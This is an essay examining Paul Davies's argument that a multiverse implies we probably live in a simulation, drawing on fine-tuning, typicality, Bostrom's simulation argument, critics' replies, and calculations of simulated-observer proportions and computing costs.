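# Paul Davies's argument that a multiverse would make us probably simulated

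## Fine-tuning, many universes and simulated observers

In 2003 the physicist Paul Davies argued that if there is a multiverse, a huge or infinite collection of universes with different physical constants, then our own world is probably a simulation. Among so many universes, some civilisations would build computers able to simulate whole worlds with conscious inhabitants, and these simulated worlds would come to outnumber the real ones. Davies considered this conclusion absurd and took it as a reason to reject the multiverse, at least in its extreme forms.

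### Fine-tuning

The main observational support for a multiverse comes from fine-tuning, the fact that life seems possible only if certain physical constants and initial conditions lie in narrow ranges. Davies collected six examples in his 2004 review, *Multiverse Cosmological Models*.

One example of fine-tuning concerns the strong nuclear force, which holds protons and neutrons together in atomic nuclei. At its actual strength, it cannot bind two protons into a nucleus by themselves. Davies writes that it could if it were about 4 per cent stronger. The pairs would soon decay into deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and in the hot early universe the deuterium would have fused into helium until no hydrogen remained. Without hydrogen there would be no water, and no stable hydrogen-burning stars like the Sun to keep a planet warm for billions of years. The cosmologist Max Tegmark writes in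 *Parallel Universes* (2003) that two protons could also bind if the electromagnetic force, which pushes protons apart, were 4 per cent weaker, and that the Sun would then immediately explode.

The other example is the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space. It is the simplest candidate for dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The constant is about 10⁻¹²³ times the Planck density, the natural unit of density derived from gravity and quantum mechanics. No accepted theory explains why it is so small but not zero. A large positive value would drive matter apart before gravity could gather it. According to Davies, galaxies would have serious trouble forming at ten times the measured value. With a large negative value, the universe would collapse before observers had time to evolve.

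It is unclear how surprising a window of a few per cent should be, because its probability depends on the range over which the force could have varied and how probability is distributed over that range. If the range were infinite and every value equally likely, any finite window would be infinitely improbable. Davies raises this difficulty and adds that changing from a uniform to a logarithmic distribution can alter the odds dramatically.

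### Where the other universes would come from

A multiverse can explain fine-tuning only if many sets of constants are possible and some process makes them actual. String theory, which attempts to describe all particles and forces, including gravity, in a single theory, provides the possible sets. It works most naturally in ten or eleven dimensions of space and time, though we perceive only four. The extra dimensions are curled up too small to notice. They can curl up in a vast number of ways, each producing a different vacuum, a state of empty space with its own particles, force strengths and cosmological constant. Davies cites an estimate of more than 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua. Physicists call the collection the string landscape.

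The process is eternal inflation. Inflation is a burst of exponential expansion that standard cosmology places at or near the beginning of our universe. In the physicist Andrei Linde's version, it never ends everywhere at once. In places, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum forms by the same quantum tunnelling that lets particles escape from a radioactive nucleus, and grows into a universe with one of the landscape's many sets of constants. Because bubbles keep forming without end, even very rare vacua turn up somewhere. We could not hope to see these other universes, because a typical inflationary region is, by Linde's figures, some 10 to the power of ten billion centimetres across, while the part of the universe we can observe measures about 10²⁸ centimetres.

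None of this is established physics. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, thinks the evidence points towards a multiverse, as far as anyone understands string theory. But he stresses that no experiment has verified string theory or the multiverse, and that the multiverse is not a rigorous mathematical consequence of the theory.

If the bubbles do exist, most of them have an enormous cosmological constant and contain nothing of interest. A few have constants that allow galaxies, stars and perhaps life, and any observers must live in those few. This is called observer selection. Tegmark illustrates it with the mass of the Sun. Life as we know it on Earth requires a solar mass between 1.6 and 2.4 × 10³⁰ kilograms, and the Sun's is 2.0 × 10³⁰, although stars can range from about 10²⁹ to 10³² kilograms. This isn't mysterious, because there are many stars and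 we naturally live near a suitable one. The multiverse explanation applies the same reasoning to the constants of physics, although astronomers can see other stars but not other bubbles.

### From a modest multiverse to Level IV

Tegmark sorts multiverse proposals into four levels. The most modest, Level I, consists of the regions of ordinary space beyond our horizon, the distance from which light has had time to reach us. These regions have the same laws as ours and differ only in how matter was first arranged. If space is infinite and matter fills it evenly enough, every arrangement recurs somewhere, including an exact copy of any given person about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away, by Tegmark's rough estimate. This requires no new physics, but it does not explain why the constants suit life, since they are the same everywhere at Level I. Explaining that requires at least Level II, the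 bubble universes of eternal inflation. Level III consists of the branching worlds in one interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Tegmark thinks add no new kinds of universe to the first two levels.

At Level IV, every mathematically consistent universe exists. Tegmark proposes this because physics otherwise leaves open why some equations describe a real world and others do not. If all of them do, there is no difference to explain. Level IV also includes simulated worlds. A computer's memory at any moment can be written as one very long whole number, and running a program means applying a fixed rule that turns each number into the next. That rule is a mathematical structure, so Tegmark includes it in Level IV.

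Davies thinks it is reasonable to accept that there are some regions beyond our cosmic horizon and, given current physics, that some version of a multiverse exists. But he describes a slippery slope from there to Tegmark's largest version, and expects most people to stop believing at some point along it.

### The typicality assumption

Observer selection alone implies only that we will find the constants somewhere within the habitable range. To predict where in that range, we also need the typicality assumption, which is the rule that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all observers in some chosen class.

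Dark energy shows how the rule works. Suppose the cosmological constant varies at random from one universe to another, with every value between a huge negative number and a huge positive one equally likely. Observers can arise only within a much narrower band around zero. If they are about equally common throughout that band, a randomly chosen observer has a one in ten chance of seeing a value smaller in size than a tenth of the limit, and a one in a thousand chance of seeing one smaller than a thousandth of it. A typical observer should therefore see a constant not far below the largest that permits life. If astronomers had found a constant vastly smaller than life requires, that would have been evidence against the multiverse explanation and for some deeper principle that pushes the constant towards zero. Davies's review puts the observed value at about a tenth of the limit, which fits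 a random draw well enough.

The fit is looser than that figure suggests. The physicist Steven Weinberg worked out the first such limit in 1987. By Janssen's numbers, it was about a hundred times the value astronomers later found for the constant, which would make our value closer to a one-in-a-hundred draw.

Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, modelled how much of a universe's ordinary matter ever turns into stars at different values of the constant, rather than using a sharp limit. They assumed that the number of observers rises in proportion to this share. The share falls slowly as the constant increases, dropping below 5 per cent only when the constant exceeds a hundred times its observed value. On that assumption, the median observer would measure a constant 539 times ours, and only 0.5 per cent of observers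 would measure one as low as ours or lower. Earlier studies that counted observers in a similar way had found between about 2 and 13 per cent.

These percentages depend heavily on assumptions that no observation settles. When Sorini and colleagues assumed that the energy scale behind the constant, rather than the constant itself, is equally likely to take any value, their figure rose from 0.5 to 39 per cent. In one of the earlier studies, the figure ranged from 2 to 93 per cent depending on the measure, the rule for assigning proportions within an infinite collection, where counting alone doesn't define them. So the dark-energy test is meaningful only for someone who has fixed these assumptions in advance.

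The assumption leads to a clear conclusion in another case. In the 1890s Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that our orderly surroundings are a rare chance fluctuation in an infinite universe that is mostly in featureless equilibrium. Observers could not exist in the featureless parts, so we would have to live in a fluctuation. But observers need order only on the scale of a solar system, and small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones. A typical observer in Boltzmann's universe would therefore see order nearby and chaos beyond it. We see order as far as our telescopes reach, which Davies counts as strong evidence against Boltzmann's hypothesis.

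Cosmologists also rely on typicality in less exotic work. For example, they may say that measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, rule out a certain curved model of space at 99.9 per cent confidence. Tegmark explains that this means fewer than one region in a thousand of such a space would show a pattern like the one we see. The inference works only if our region is not highly unusual.

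Multiverse theorists cannot easily do without an assumption about which observations are typical. In a large enough multiverse, observers somewhere make every possible observation, so the theory would have allowed for whatever we measured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) that such a cosmology has observational consequences only if we assume that some kinds of observation are more typical than others. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025), the tenth paper in a series that tries to derive such consequences, acknowledges that most cosmologists still think the multiverse makes no testable predictions. It responds by constructing probability distributions for what observers should see. Davies's argument applies the same assumption to a class of observers that includes simulated ones.

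### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom had by then given his own reasons for taking simulated observers seriously. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considers civilisations that reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physical law allows. Such a civilisation could run ancestor-simulations, which recreate the mental lives of its forebears in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. From a short formula for the proportion of people who are simulated, he concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

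1. Almost no civilisations at our level of development survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations have any interest in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The argument requires that a computer running the right program would be conscious, a view that Bostrom calls widely accepted but does not defend. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Such a computer could do this in one second using less than a millionth of its power. If even a small share of civilisations reached that stage and chose to run such simulations, simulated people would vastly outnumber unsimulated people. Someone who knew that most people like themselves were simulated, and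 had no evidence about their own case, ought to conclude that they probably were too.

The simulation argument is the claim that one of the three statements must hold. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a simulation, which follows only if the third statement is true. Many people accept the argument but reject the hypothesis because they expect civilisations to destroy themselves or lose interest in running simulations. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three statements. In the FAQ he gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to give a figure.

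Bostrom's simulation argument does not require a multiverse. Its premises concern what civilisations like ours could build, so it applies just as well in a single finite universe. Bostrom deliberately left infinite worlds out of his 2003 paper, because the proportion of simulated people is undefined if there are infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones.

### Martin Rees in the Matrix

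Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a defender of the multiverse, was among those who joined the two ideas. He had already debated the multiverse with Davies on Edge, a website where scientists publish essays and talks. Davies (2002) described in *Universe or multiverse, that is the question?* the fashion among leading physicists for supposing a "stupendous array" of other realities. Rees replied in *Many Universes?* that the existence of other universes was a genuine scientific question, and that he suspected the answer might be yes.

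Rees (2003) goes further in *In the Matrix*, a talk that Edge published in May 2003. He first argues that there were many Big Bangs governed by different laws, and that ours happens to allow complexity. He then observes that evolution has probably not reached its peak with us, and that some other universes may have even more room for complexity than ours. The most complex things in them might be computers far beyond any we can conceive, able to simulate a large fraction of an entire universe. One universe could hold many such computers, each running many simulations. Simulations would then outnumber universes, and we would probably be "artificial life" ourselves.

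Rees does not discuss the first two of Bostrom's three alternatives, that civilisations die out before they can build such machines or never care to use them for this purpose. He thinks the multiverse is varied enough to ensure that the capacity exists somewhere. He concludes that "we may not be the deepest reality, we may be a simulation". He found this disconcerting and called it an extraordinary consequence, but he did not give up the multiverse because of it. Davies's review cites the talk as an example of a multiverse proponent being willing to count simulated universes among the others.

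## How Davies argues from a multiverse to a simulated world

Davies made the argument in newspaper articles, a review paper, a book, a book chapter and an interview between 2003 and 2015. The wording and emphasis changed over those years, but the underlying reasoning has eight steps:

1. A sufficiently large multiverse contains many technological civilisations.
2. Some of them can create conscious observers artificially, along with a world for those observers to live in.
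3. Each of these civilisations can make very many such worlds, and some of the worlds may contain simulations of their own.
4. So fake universes outnumber real ones. (A fake universe, in Davies's usage, is a simulated world whose conscious inhabitants cannot tell that it is simulated.)
5. We should regard ourselves as typical observers.
6. So we probably live in a fake universe.
7. That conclusion is unacceptable.
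8. So we should reject the multiverse, at least if we take it at face value.

Steps 1 to 6 form an argument that we are simulated. A believer in the multiverse can accept them and stop there, as Rees did. Steps 7 and 8 turn the argument into a reductio ad absurdum, which means rejecting a claim because it leads to a contradiction or an unacceptable conclusion.

The multiverse matters most in step 1. In a single universe of limited size, civilisations might be so rare or short-lived that none builds a simulator, but in a large enough multiverse, anything physically possible happens somewhere. Step 5 is the typicality assumption, a rule Davies's opponents use themselves and that he uses against them.

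### From many universes to fake ones

The earliest text is *A Brief History of the Multiverse*, published in The New York Times on 12 April 2003, five weeks before Edge published Rees's talk. Davies spends more than half of it explaining fine-tuning and the scientific case for a multiverse. He then objects that nobody can test whether the other universes exist, and that appealing to everything to explain one particular thing is no explanation. Near the end, he raises simulations as a problem in the "small print". He argues that among the many universes like ours, some will contain civilisations that learn to simulate consciousness and eventually build whole virtual worlds. For every original world there would be a stupendous number of virtual ones. Davies does not mention typical observers here, and he concludes only that we have no reason to expect our world to be real rather than simulated.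 This is weaker than step 6, which says that our world is probably simulated.

In *Reality in the melting pot*, published in the Guardian on 23 September 2003, Davies puts more weight on simulations inside simulations. A universal computer can run any program, including one that imitates another universal computer. Davies infers that a simulated world could simulate a further world, and so on without end, producing a "limitless tower of virtual multiverses" that swamps the real one. He presents this as something mathematicians have proved. They have proved it for computers, but the proof doesn't settle whether anyone in the simulated worlds would be conscious. Davies also asks, without pursuing the point, whether there is any fundamental difference between reality and a good enough simulation. If there were none, it would be harder to say why living in a simulation is absurd.

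Davies gives a more careful version in his 2004 review. He notes that multiverse theorists usually take an "observer" to be a complex biological organism, but that most scientists are prepared to consider conscious machines too. Even if only a tiny minority of universes are habitable, there would still be an enormous number of them, and infinitely many in eternal inflation. Davies therefore thinks it "all but inevitable" that some fraction of them contain civilisations that simulate conscious beings. He now states the typicality assumption openly. Because a randomly selected observer is overwhelmingly likely to live in a fake universe, he concludes, citing Bostrom, that ours is very probably fake. In this version, nested simulations only reinforce the argument, and only for supporters of strong AI, the view that a digital computer running the right program would be conscious.

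Another reason Davies gives for expecting more fake universes than real ones is that virtual reality is a lot cheaper than the real thing. He made this point in *Be warned, this could be the matrix* (2004), a Sydney Morning Herald article that Club Troppo's *A sermon on Sunday* (2004) quotes at length, and repeated it in 2015. He does not explain in any of these texts why civilisations able to make so many fake worlds would choose to do so, which leaves Bostrom's second alternative open.

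Davies relaxed the assumption about consciousness in *Universes galore*, his chapter in *Universe or Multiverse?* (2007), a collection edited by the cosmologist Bernard Carr. He assumes only that being an observer is the product of physical processes, such as electrochemical activity in the brain. He says it follows that a sufficiently advanced technology could produce observers. This might require only better computers or, as the physicist Roger Penrose argues, a new kind of technology. "For my purposes, it does not matter," Davies writes. Bostrom's argument depends on strong AI, so a reader who rejects strong AI can dismiss Bostrom's argument but would need another reason to dismiss Davies's.

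However, the weaker assumption does not support Davies's claim that there could be an endless series of nested worlds. That claim relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a universal computer can carry out any step-by-step mechanical calculation. If consciousness needs something other than computation, the thesis gives no reason to think that simulated people could create conscious people in turn. Even without an endless series, fake universes might outnumber real ones, because each real civilisation could make many.

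### The Goldilocks Enigma

Davies discusses the argument at greatest length in his 2006 book *The Goldilocks Enigma*, published in the United States as *Cosmic Jackpot*. Shenvi Apologetics' *A Short Review of Davies' The Goldilocks Enigma* says he discusses simulated universes for about fourteen pages. The reviewer finds the link between the multiverse and simulation particularly interesting, but thinks there are reasonable ways around the objection.

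The physicist Chad Orzel gives a fuller account of the argument in *Cosmic Jackpot by Paul Davies*. Beings elsewhere in the multiverse might make a fake universe, either by simulating it on a computer or by physically constructing it. Since either would take them relatively little effort, fake universes should vastly outnumber natural ones. Davies then applies the principle of mediocrity, the rule that our situation should not be exceptional, and concludes that our universe is most likely a fake.

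Orzel objects that the principle of mediocrity is a rule of thumb, not a law of nature. As an example, he hit his number pad and produced a string of 21 digits, which had a one in 10²¹ chance of coming up. He is right that unlikely things happen and that the principle can fail, but this does not tell us when to expect it to fail. A person with a lottery ticket should expect to lose before seeing the draw, even though some ticket will win. To reject this step of Davies's argument, a critic needs a reason to think that we are among the exceptions, or that simulated people should not be counted in the same group as us.

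Physics World's *Seeking anthropic answers* (2006) compares the idea with the old philosophical puzzle of how someone can be sure they are not a brain in a vat, fed with artificial sensations. The reviewer traces this scepticism to Descartes and suggests that physicists should perhaps stay silent on such questions until they have better theories and data. But dismissing scepticism in general does not answer Davies, because he claims that the multiverse makes such a deception probable, while the sceptic's puzzle requires only that it is possible.

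The same review connects Davies's argument to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" problem. The problem arises if we favour theories that predict more observers, on the grounds that we would then be more likely to exist. A philosopher who reasoned this way could favour a vast universe over a small one so strongly that no observation could outweigh the preference. Davies's argument does not need this rule, because he takes the multiverse as given and asks which of its observers we are likely to be.

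Reviewers differ on how seriously Davies took the conclusion. The novelist Andrew Crumey (2006), in *The Goldilocks Enigma by Paul Davies*, reports that Davies remains "cautious" about the multiverse and cannot accept that our cosmos is a dot in "a multiverse of possible phonies". But the astronomer Patrick Moore (2006), in *Fake, fluke or pawn in a master plan?*, notes that the closing chapter lists a fake universe, a lucky accident, a unique universe and a multiverse among the possible ultimate explanations. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and critic of string theory, writes in his review of *The Goldilocks Enigma* that Davies ultimately finds all the answers unsatisfactory.

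Davies was milder still in an interview for Salon's *We are meant to be here* (2007). He called a simulated universe a logical possibility to which "we must be open", since nobody inside a good simulation could detect it. He did not mention the multiverse in that answer or call the idea absurd. This makes step 7 harder to state precisely. If we should take the simulation hypothesis seriously, a theory is not refuted just because it makes that hypothesis likely. Davies has to say what is wrong with the conclusion, and he gives three different answers across his writings.

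### Creators return

Davies complains in the New York Times that the multiverse brings back the creator its supporters wanted to do without. The inhabitants of a virtual world are related to the system simulating them as human beings are to the traditional Creator. If those inhabitants build simulations themselves, they become creators too. Davies describes an infinite regress of gods and worlds, each inside another.

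In the 2007 chapter, Davies calls the simulator a "Grand Software Engineer", who can create and destroy universes at will, devise their laws and perform miracles. He regards this as a poor result because he thinks that saying God did it explains nothing unless we have some other reason to believe in a cosmic designer. Many physicists welcomed the multiverse because it seemed to explain fine-tuning without a designer, but Davies thinks it leads back to one.

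Davies also uses the simulators to support his larger claim that Tegmark's Level IV multiverse is equivalent to "naive deism". Naive deism is the belief in a designer who picks one universe to make real from an infinite list of possible ones. Both rely on an infinite system that nobody can observe, and both require us to discard an infinite amount of information to explain one finite universe. Some Level IV worlds would also contain miracles, such as water turning into wine, and thoroughly convincing religious revelations.

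Davies considers the objection that worlds in which a god seems to be at work would make up a small part of Level IV, so a random observer would be unlikely to live in one. He answers that this overlooks simulations. If most observers live in worlds that somebody made, then it is normal to have a creator.

One could read this as an argument for God rather than against the multiverse. Davies acknowledges this reading in a nearly identical passage that Club Troppo quoted in 2004, where he says that many people would see the argument as a reductio of the multiverse rather than a justification of deism. He then says his own point is that the extreme multiverse means giving up the idea of a rationally ordered real world.

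### Science loses its point

In the Guardian, Davies writes that science would be "reduced to a charade", because the simulators could invent any "pseudo-laws" they liked and keep changing them. Crumey mentions a playful version of this idea from the cosmologist John Barrow, who suggested that the makers of a fake world might reveal that it was fake by adjusting its laws over time.

Davies has a second worry, which applies even if a simulation runs on fixed laws without interference. The reasons why our world has the laws it does would lie with its makers, in a world that we cannot examine, and the truth would be, as he puts it in the New York Times, "forever beyond our ken". Learning about the makers might not help, since they could be simulated themselves.

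Davies develops this in 2007 with a variation on an old story in which the Earth rests on a turtle, that turtle on another, and so on for ever. Nested simulations would be worse, because each world could contain many simulations, each containing many more. Davies calls the result a "turtle fractal", after the branching patterns that repeat at every scale. If that were the ultimate reality, investigating it scientifically would have little point, and the notion of explanation would be meaningless. He considers this view as pointless as solipsism, the belief that only one's own mind exists.

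In the book, Davies seems to draw a more practical lesson. Anthony Campbell (2006), in his review *The Goldilocks Enigma*, reports that the simulation hypothesis is impossible to disprove but best ignored, because science would be pointless if it were true. This advice about how to treat the hypothesis gives no reason to reject the multiverse, unless a theory that makes science pointless must therefore be false.

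### The physics turns out to be fake

In the 2004 review, Davies also objects that if a multiverse makes it likely that we are simulated, we can no longer infer that other universes exist. Physicists make that inference by extending theories based on observations here, such as inflation and quantum mechanics, to regions that nobody can observe. In a simulation, though, the laws we observe are probably features of the simulation, and Davies says we have no reason to suppose that the simulating system applies the same physics anywhere else. This objection does not depend on anyone's dislike of creators or need for explanations.

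Davies concludes that the multiverse hypothesis seems to contain, "Gödel-like", the elements of its own invalidity. The mathematician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a statement that, in effect, asserts that it cannot be proved within a given formal system. The comparison is loose, since Davies offers no formal proof, but in both cases a system of reasoning runs into trouble when it applies to itself.

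This objection does not appear in either 2003 article or in the section on fake universes in the 2007 chapter. Davies returned to it in an interview with Robert Lawrence Kuhn, the presenter of the American television series *Closer to Truth*. In *Is Our Universe a Fake?*, Kuhn (2015) reports that Davies first gives the familiar argument that fake universes take few resources to make and that typical observers would be in one. Davies then says that we cannot use our physics to argue for multiple universes, because the same argument leads to "a fake universe with fake physics". Kuhn says this reasoning collapses in circularity.

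In the 2004 version, Davies doubts our physics only for places we cannot observe. In the 2015 version, he calls the physics itself fake. The 2004 version is enough for his purpose, because the case for a multiverse depends on extending our physics beyond what we can see. Both versions challenge the grounds for believing in a multiverse, but neither shows that there isn't one.

### How much of the multiverse Davies rejects

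In the New York Times, Davies writes that there may be "some restricted form of multiverse" and that the trouble comes from pushing the concept too far. His Guardian article targets Tegmark more clearly. There, he says some sort of multiverse "seems inevitable" given recent physics, and he introduces simulations only after describing a multiverse of all possible worlds. At the end, though, he jokes that since almost all multiverse theories predict duplicate Earths, some duplicate reader will just have finished a convincing refutation of "the entire multiverse concept".

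Davies's position in the 2004 review is harder to determine. His argument about fake universes applies to most multiverse theories, including Linde's eternal inflation. Yet in the conclusion he calls some version of a multiverse reasonable, and he attributes to most physicists the view that the proliferation of fake universes would be a reductio. He also says the multiverse idea has probably earned a permanent place in physical science.

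Davies gave his fullest account of the options in 2007. They range from the "perfectly unobjectionable" idea of distant regions with, say, slightly less dark energy to a "fantasy-verse" of arbitrary virtual realities. He prefers an explanation of fine-tuning in which life and the laws of physics develop together, and he suggests that this too might fit within a restricted multiverse. In 2015 he told Kuhn that multiple universes seem "almost inevitable" given what we know about the Big Bang, and that the danger is in using them to explain all of existence.

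Davies's argument leaves no room for the modest multiverse that he consistently allows. Steps 1 to 4 require only enough civilisations with enough computing power, not universes with every possible set of laws. By his own account in 2004, eternal inflation already provides infinitely many habitable universes. Even Tegmark's Level I, an infinite space with the same laws everywhere, would repeat our circumstances endlessly and so contain every civilisation our physics allows. If the argument works against Level IV, it also threatens these smaller multiverses, unless Davies can show that fake universes outnumber real ones only in Level IV.

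## Counting simulated and unsimulated observers

Step 4 of Davies's argument is that fake universes outnumber real ones. He infers this from the size of the multiverse, but that size doesn't affect the proportion of universes that are fake.

### Why more universes do not raise the proportion

Suppose that a share f of civilisations run simulations, and that each of these runs N simulated populations on average, all equal in size to a real population. There are then fN simulated populations for every real one, so the simulated share of all observers is

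fN / (fN + 1).

If one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations (f = 0.001) and each runs a million (N = 1,000,000), there are a thousand simulated populations for every real one, and 99.9 per cent of observers are simulated. If only one civilisation in a billion runs simulations (f = 10⁻⁹) and N stays the same, there is one simulated population for every thousand real ones, and 0.1 per cent of observers are simulated.

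The number of universes does not appear in the formula because it multiplies the numbers of simulated and real populations equally. In the second case, a multiverse with a trillion civilisations would contain a thousand that run simulations. Together they would produce a billion simulated populations, compared with a trillion real ones. A large multiverse makes it nearly certain that someone runs simulations, but it does not determine whether most observers live in them.

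Page (2007), in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*, reads Davies as arguing that if there is a multiverse, Bostrom's first two alternatives, extinction and lack of interest, do not let us avoid the conclusion that we are probably simulated. But these alternatives require only that a very small fraction of civilisations run simulations, and adding more civilisations of the same kind does not change that fraction. The argument would be right if they required that no civilisation ever runs one.

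*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* offers a reason to expect a small f. A civilisation that cannot tell whether it is simulated would endanger itself by running simulations. Its simulated people might run more, until they exhausted the computers in base reality, the unsimulated world that supports the whole chain of simulations. Or someone closer to base reality might shut the chain down first. Each civilisation therefore has a reason not to run simulations, whatever the others do. However, if N is a million, unsimulated observers are the majority only if f is below one in a million, so this fear would have to deter almost every civilisation from running simulations.

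Nobody knows what f is. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, deals with a similar uncertainty by comparing two hypotheses. Either nobody ever simulates conscious beings, in which case we are certainly in base reality, or a single base civilisation does, producing n simulated worlds in all. In the second case our chance of being in base reality is 1/(n + 1). Kipping gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half, which leads to

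P(base reality) = 1/2 + 1/(2(n + 1)).

However large n is, we are slightly more likely to be in base reality than in a simulation, because the two hypotheses have equal priors. Someone who gave the second hypothesis a prior of 90 per cent would conclude, for large n, that we are about 90 per cent likely to be simulated. A believer in a large multiverse cannot use Kipping's priors, because in a large enough multiverse someone almost certainly runs simulations. That person would still be uncertain about the size of fN.

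### How much computing a simulation needs

Davies expects N to be large because virtual worlds take few resources to create. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza disputes this in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025). He combines two physical limits. The surface area of a region restricts how much information it can hold, and erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. He assumes a computer as cold as the cosmic microwave background, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

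| Simulation | Information (bits) | Energy to encode it (erg) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe, full detail | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ | The observable universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ erg |
| Earth, full detail | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | About 3 × 10⁵⁹ | Converting a whole globular star cluster into energy |
| Earth, low detail | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ | The Sun's output over about two minutes |

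A fully detailed simulation would go down to the Planck length, about 10⁻³³ centimetres. For the low-detail Earth, Vazza uses 10⁻²¹ centimetres, the scale that corresponds to the most energetic neutrinos physicists have detected passing through the planet. An advanced civilisation could supply the energy to set up the low-detail simulation, but running it would be much harder. It would have to advance in steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest kind known physics permits, would take between about 1.3 million and 95 million years to simulate one second. Keeping up with real time would require more than 10⁷³ ergs per second, which Vazza compares to converting more than all the stars in the visible universe into energy.

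Bostrom replies that a simulation needs only to look real to the people inside it. The simulators could leave out distant or microscopic details and fill them in when somebody looks, as computer games do. If someone noticed an inconsistency, the simulators could edit that person's memories or rerun the simulation from an earlier point. Edge and Brown similarly object that Vazza does not address Bostrom's basic premise. They make this objection in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an article accompanying their commentary (Edge and Brown, 2026) in the journal that published Vazza's paper.

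The two approaches require vastly different amounts of computation. Vazza's figures imply roughly 10⁸² operations for each simulated second of the low-detail Earth, while Bostrom's 2003 estimate for the entire mental history of humankind was at most 10³⁶. Vazza argues that many people cannot share a consistent world unless the simulator models that world, and that physical experiments require the model to include very small scales. But he also allows the simulator to give astronomers fake data about everything beyond the Earth, with modest extra computation. The simulator could presumably do the same for neutrino detectors. Keeping the fake readings consistent might be difficult, but Vazza's calculation does not show that it would require computing the whole interior of the planet.

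Davies is right that a simulated world could require few resources, provided that the simulation takes shortcuts. Encoding the observable universe in full would take about 10³⁰ times the energy it contains.

A different objection is that no computer, however powerful, could simulate our universe. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can derive, and that our universe therefore cannot be a simulation. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) answers that this limits what we can know but doesn't limit what a computer can run. A computer can carry out every step of a program even if no general method can predict whether the program will ever stop. To rule out simulation, one would have to show that nature performs computations that no ordinary computer can, and there is no evidence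 that it does.

### Universes with more powerful computers

Davies's best reply to the formula is that universes differ. Adding universes like ours leaves the average number of simulations per civilisation unchanged, but adding universes with far better computers could raise it. If only one civilisation in a million runs simulations, but each of these runs 10¹², the average is a million per civilisation, and more than 99.999 per cent of observers would be simulated.

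A few extreme cases can dominate such an average. It becomes infinite if the share of civilisations running at least N simulations falls no faster than 1/N. Caution among ordinary civilisations would then make no difference, because a handful of reckless ones with huge computers would supply nearly all the observers.

Vazza provides some support for this reply. He generated a million imaginary universes by varying six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, over twenty orders of magnitude. In many of them, the low-detail simulation of Earth could run in real time on power comparable to a nuclear reactor's, after adjusting for the different physics. His energy argument therefore applies to simulators who share our physics, as they would throughout Tegmark's Level I, but not necessarily to others.

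But Vazza assumes that intelligent life could arise in all these universes, whereas the case for a multiverse begins with fine-tuning. If changing a force by a few per cent prevents life, then universes whose constants differ from ours by orders of magnitude probably contain nobody to build the computers. Davies could appeal to forms of life unlike ours, but this would weaken the fine-tuning that the multiverse is supposed to explain. His reply works best at Level IV, where some universes have entirely different laws and might allow unlimited computing, so he has some reason to think that fake universes are a worse problem for Level IV than for the modest multiverse he accepts.

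### Observers with evidence like ours

Even if most observers are simulated, most observers with our evidence may not be. Our evidence includes the values of many physical constants, and we should compare ourselves with observers who would find the same things. In Bostrom's argument, simulated observers would have evidence like that of the simulators' real ancestors, because the simulators are recreating those ancestors. But simulators in a universe with different physics have no obvious reason to create a world like ours.

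Suppose there are a million simulated populations for every real one, but only one in a billion simulated populations has evidence like ours, compared with one in a thousand real populations. Then equal numbers of simulated and real populations have our evidence, and our chance of being simulated is 50 per cent. Davies therefore needs a premise about which worlds simulators choose to make, as well as one about how many they make.

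Barrow suggested that simulated worlds would show occasional faults and drifting laws, and Page expects even more chaos if most simulators resemble today's teenagers. We observe none of this, which is some evidence against our being in a badly made simulation, though Bostrom would expect advanced simulators to prevent or conceal such faults.

Another way to resist Davies's argument is to give up the typicality assumption. In *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016), the physicist Sean Carroll considers it reasonable to assume that we are typical of a group whose members are all basically alike, but finds no justification for assuming this when the group is highly varied and we know specific things about our own position. Following the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, he calls the assumption a fake kind of humility, because saying that we are typical amounts to claiming that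 typical observers throughout the multiverse are like us.

Someone who wants to keep the dark-energy prediction cannot take this option. That prediction treats us as a random draw from observers who measure different values of the cosmological constant. The simulation argument needs only a weaker rule, which treats us as a random draw from observers whose evidence is the same as ours. Bostrom calls this rule the Bland Indifference Principle and notes that it is a special case of the stronger one. Anyone who accepts the stronger rule must therefore accept the weaker one, though someone could consistently accept only the weaker.

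Giving up typicality altogether is consistent, but it makes some theories impossible to test against each other. Page imagines one theory that predicts a single observation of one kind and a million of another, and a second theory that reverses the numbers. Both theories imply that both kinds of observation occur somewhere, so unless it matters how often each occurs, neither observation is evidence for one theory over the other. A multiverse theorist who keeps typicality has to reject another premise to avoid Davies's conclusion, for example that simulated observers with our evidence are numerous, or that they are conscious.

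### Proportions in an infinite multiverse

All these calculations require a definite proportion of observers to be simulated, but an infinite multiverse may have no such proportion. Suppose infinitely many real populations (R) each run exactly two simulated ones (S). If we list each real population followed by its two simulations, we get R S S R S S and so on, and two-thirds of the list is simulated. But we could instead list three real populations, then one simulated one, then the next three real ones, and so on. Only a quarter of this list is simulated, yet it still includes every population exactly once, because neither kind runs out.

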